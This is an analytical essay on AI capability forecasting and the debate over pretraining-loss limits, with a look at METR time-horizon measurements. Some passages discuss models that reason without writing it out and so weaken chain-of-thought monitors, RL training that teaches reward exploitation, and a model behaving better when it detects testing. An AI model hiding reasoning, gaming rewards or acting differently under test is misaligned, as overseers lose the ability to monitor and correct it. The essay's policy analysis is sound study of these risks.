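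Better reasoning should help in many fields at once, including ones that developers never trained for, though the evidence is mixed. Scores rose on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and Epoch AI warns that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check either. A jump in mathematics is therefore a better guide to gains in computer security, where a computer can also check success, than to gains in laboratory biology.

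Knowledge and reasoning should also improve at different times. A model acquires most of its facts during pretraining, but the gains from GPT-4o to o3 and between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that its reasoning can improve for months afterwards. A safety test run early in post-training can therefore become outdated before the model's release.

More computation per question should help reasoning and do little for recall. Writing out steps can also help models retrieve facts, but that benefit disappeared on Li's most obscure questions. Performance on simulated network attacks, however, kept rising with computation, so a test that allows little computation will probably underestimate what a model can do in computer security.

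Small models should catch up quickly on reasoning and slowly on facts. Suppose a capability now requires 1 trillion parameters. If the required size halves every 3.5 months, as under the Densing Law, the capability would need about 93 billion parameters after one year and about 9 billion after two. If it depends on rare facts, it would still need about 630 billion after two years by Li's central estimate, and about 300 billion even at the upper end of his range. The Densing Law comes from fairly easy benchmarks, so it may not hold for harder skills.

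Access to search makes this difference smaller. A 9-billion-parameter model that can look up facts depends more on searching and reading well than on remembering. Dangerous knowledge would then be confined to large models only if it were unpublished or hard to find. Some practical laboratory advice may be, but PHP's source code is public and easy to find.

### Two years with a frozen base model

Suppose developers stopped improving their base models but kept working on everything else. We can roughly forecast Epoch AI's index in that case from Ivanov's regression on open-weight reasoning models, using his growth rate at equal loss as a proxy for growth with a frozen base model.

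| Base model | Points per year | Points after two years | Range after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving | 13.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 to 29.8 (90% interval) |
| Frozen | 6.9 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.0 (95% interval) |

The freeze would reduce the gain by 12.8 points, and developers would need another 22 months to make up the difference. Models would still improve a great deal in those two years, since the remaining gain of 13.8 points is more than the 11.5 that separate o3 from GPT-5.4 Pro.

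The calculation assumes that post-training would add 6.9 points every year to the same base model. The gains could shrink as the easy ones run out, or grow because developers could move money and researchers from pretraining to RL.

It also treats equal loss as if it meant the same base model, but two models with equal loss in Ivanov's data are usually different networks. The newer one may have trained on more worked solutions, which a frozen base model could not absorb in pretraining. The figure of 6.9 points therefore describes a limit on loss better than it describes a true freeze. Some open-weight developers also train on answers from stronger models, which would improve more slowly if everyone stopped pretraining.

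The forecast is less certain for closed models. Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier is 16.6 points a year. If 52% of that growth continued at fixed loss, the frontier would gain about 17 points in two years instead of 33. But another change as large as the introduction of written reasoning would make that forecast much too low.

The index also doesn't show which capabilities would improve. A frozen base model would learn little new virology, although better reasoning could help it recall more of what it has stored. RL could still make it much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so cybersecurity risk would probably rise faster than the average score suggests.

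### Pachocki's common limits

This forecast bears on a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements (main passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

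The passage doesn't say where the first limit should be, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model reached 0.732 in November. At the rate that Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026, the loss would fall into that range within two and a half months and below it after four. At the rate before 2026, reaching the range would take about a year and a half. The 2026 rate is uncertain, but even at the low end of the estimated speed-up, OpenAI would reach the range in about four months.

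The strongest case for the proposal rests on two weaknesses of benchmarks, which only detect abilities that somebody thought to test and stop being useful once models score near 100%. According to Machine Heart, Pachocki argues that loss sums up broad ability in one number, is harder to max out and can warn of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Developers can also measure loss before they start RL, and that matters because RL may carry risks of its own.

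OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they get better at reasoning without writing it out, which supports this case. If monitors depend on written reasoning, limiting how far loss can fall would slow the growth of the ability that makes monitors less reliable. It would also give more time to reach the milestone.

Loss is also a better measure of a model than the amount of computation used to train it. Machine Heart notes that two frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, and the company has been asking since June for it to be set at 10²⁵. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already objected that planned laws relied on pretraining scale while companies were turning to reasoning done when a model is used. The same objection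 applies to limits on loss.

Pachocki himself acknowledges several problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists them as the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to practical safety tests, advances outside pretraining and an unknown floor. Comparing companies is probably the easiest problem to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Ivanov corrected for such differences in his own measurements, and an outside body could test every model on the same hidden text.

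The choice of text matters more for biology. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a developer could add thousands of virology papers to the training data and hardly change the measured loss. A limit meant to slow the growth of hazardous knowledge would also need to measure loss on hidden text from the hazardous fields.

### Kaplan's objections

In a December 4 reply, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

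Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable.

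A developer could also use a less extreme trick, multiplying all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and giving the remaining tenth to a meaningless token. The model would rank the real tokens as before, but its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to 0.866, close to that of GPT-4.5. An auditor could easily undo this change.

Kaplan's own examples, as Machine Heart reports them, would be harder to catch. They include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training goals, and using a model that doesn't predict the next token. A company may have good reasons for any of these, so an auditor could find it hard to say what counts as cheating.

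Kaplan argues that a capabilities index is harder to manipulate than loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could raise it while losing almost no revenue, but to lower its index score it would have to make a worse product or lie. This argument is good for released models but weaker for internal ones, because a company could lower their scores by giving them a small token budget or poor software during the test.

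He also worries that a limit on loss would push developers to use smaller base models and much more RL. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If a reward contains a mistake, intensive training can teach a model to exploit the mistake and to put too much weight on its score. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

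Kaplan supports this worry with results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, had a misalignment score of 3.19 (lower is better), compared with 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

These scores are weak evidence about a limit on loss. Anthropic compared base models of different strength and didn't vary the amount of RL, so the scores don't show what more RL would do to a small base model. Kaplan also notes that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit. He accepts that stronger base models can hide more of their reasoning, but he expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

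### How much a limit would achieve

Pachocki and Kaplan agree that RL can raise a model's ability without lowering its loss. The important question for policy is how much more RL could add if base models stopped improving. If Ivanov's figures apply in that case, a limit on how far loss can fall would roughly halve the pace of progress. If the rise from GPT-4o to o3 is a better guide, the same limit would barely slow progress. Ivanov's figure is probably closer for a year without another such jump, though it could still be too low.

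Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, conclude that the limit would help slow AI, though less than other measures would. They think it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build more capable AI despite the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. These methods could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once the limit ended or a company broke it, and anyone who stole them could use them even earlier.

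According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to keep sharing loss data but would base limits on a capabilities index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. If companies reported both loss and index scores for every model, researchers could repeat Ivanov's regression on closed models and help settle how much a limit on loss could do.

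### Measuring whole tasks

Evaluators usually can't tell how much of a gain is knowledge and how much is reasoning, so they test the finished system on complete tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of this kind. Evaluators can use it to detect that models are becoming more capable even when nobody knows why.

A longer time horizon doesn't show what made a model improve. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an essay written before GPT-5's release, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long tasks tend to need specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore extend its time horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at staying on course through a long task.

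The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Only 31 tasks would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

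The strongest models soon became too capable for this collection to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A measurement this imprecise can't show whether a model is on trend or a year ahead of it.

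METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

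In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models made some progress on test design. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

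These results suggest that RL has helped most where a computer can check the answer. They don't rule out a slower general improvement in reasoning, because people also disagree about what makes a good test or a good argument. OpenAI has found a similar gap. Its models do worse on tasks that its employees assign than on the easier tasks in METR's original collection. A forecaster who extended the coding trend to all research work would probably overestimate the models' abilities.

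Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports METR's estimate that research progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic didn't let METR publish the company's own estimate of how much came from fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms rather than better training methods. That estimate would help a forecaster judge whether the pace can last, although it wouldn't separate knowledge from reasoning.

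While the split is unknown, evaluators can plan for either possibility by testing a model with and without search, at several token budgets, and after each round of post-training. If the results differ, the highest score is the safest basis for decisions about danger, because a determined user can supply documents and pay for more computation.

### Early signs

The most direct sign is the difference between a model's scores with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of biology questions correctly from memory and 50% with the facts. If its successor scores 45% from memory and still 50% with the facts, it has mainly learned or recalled more of them, and further knowledge could add only 5 points.

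If the successor instead scores 75% with the facts, it uses them much better but recalls them no more often, since 30/50 and 45/75 are both 60%. This would be more worrying in the short term, because anyone who can find the facts could already score 75% with the model.

It would also help to track changes at a fixed model size. If models of the same size began to recall more obscure facts, developers would have found a way to store or retrieve more of them, breaking the trend in Li's data. If small models without search quickly matched large ones on a dangerous task, the task would probably depend more on skill than on rare facts. If the small models needed search to catch up, their limit would more likely be knowledge.

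Testing models without letting them write out their reasoning can show whether pretraining is adding more than facts. The length of mathematics problems that models could solve this way was doubling about every nine months in 2025. A faster rate on newly written problems, along with falling loss, would suggest that base models were getting better at reasoning internally. It would also be an early warning that monitors of written reasoning were missing more of the models' reasoning.

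The clearest sign of a general gain in reasoning would be improvement in many fields that developers had not trained the model for. METR's test-design task provides weak evidence of this, but AI companies have strong incentives to train their models for AI research. Equal gains in several unrelated fields, with no new training data for them and no change in factual recall, would be much harder to explain by stored knowledge or learned methods.
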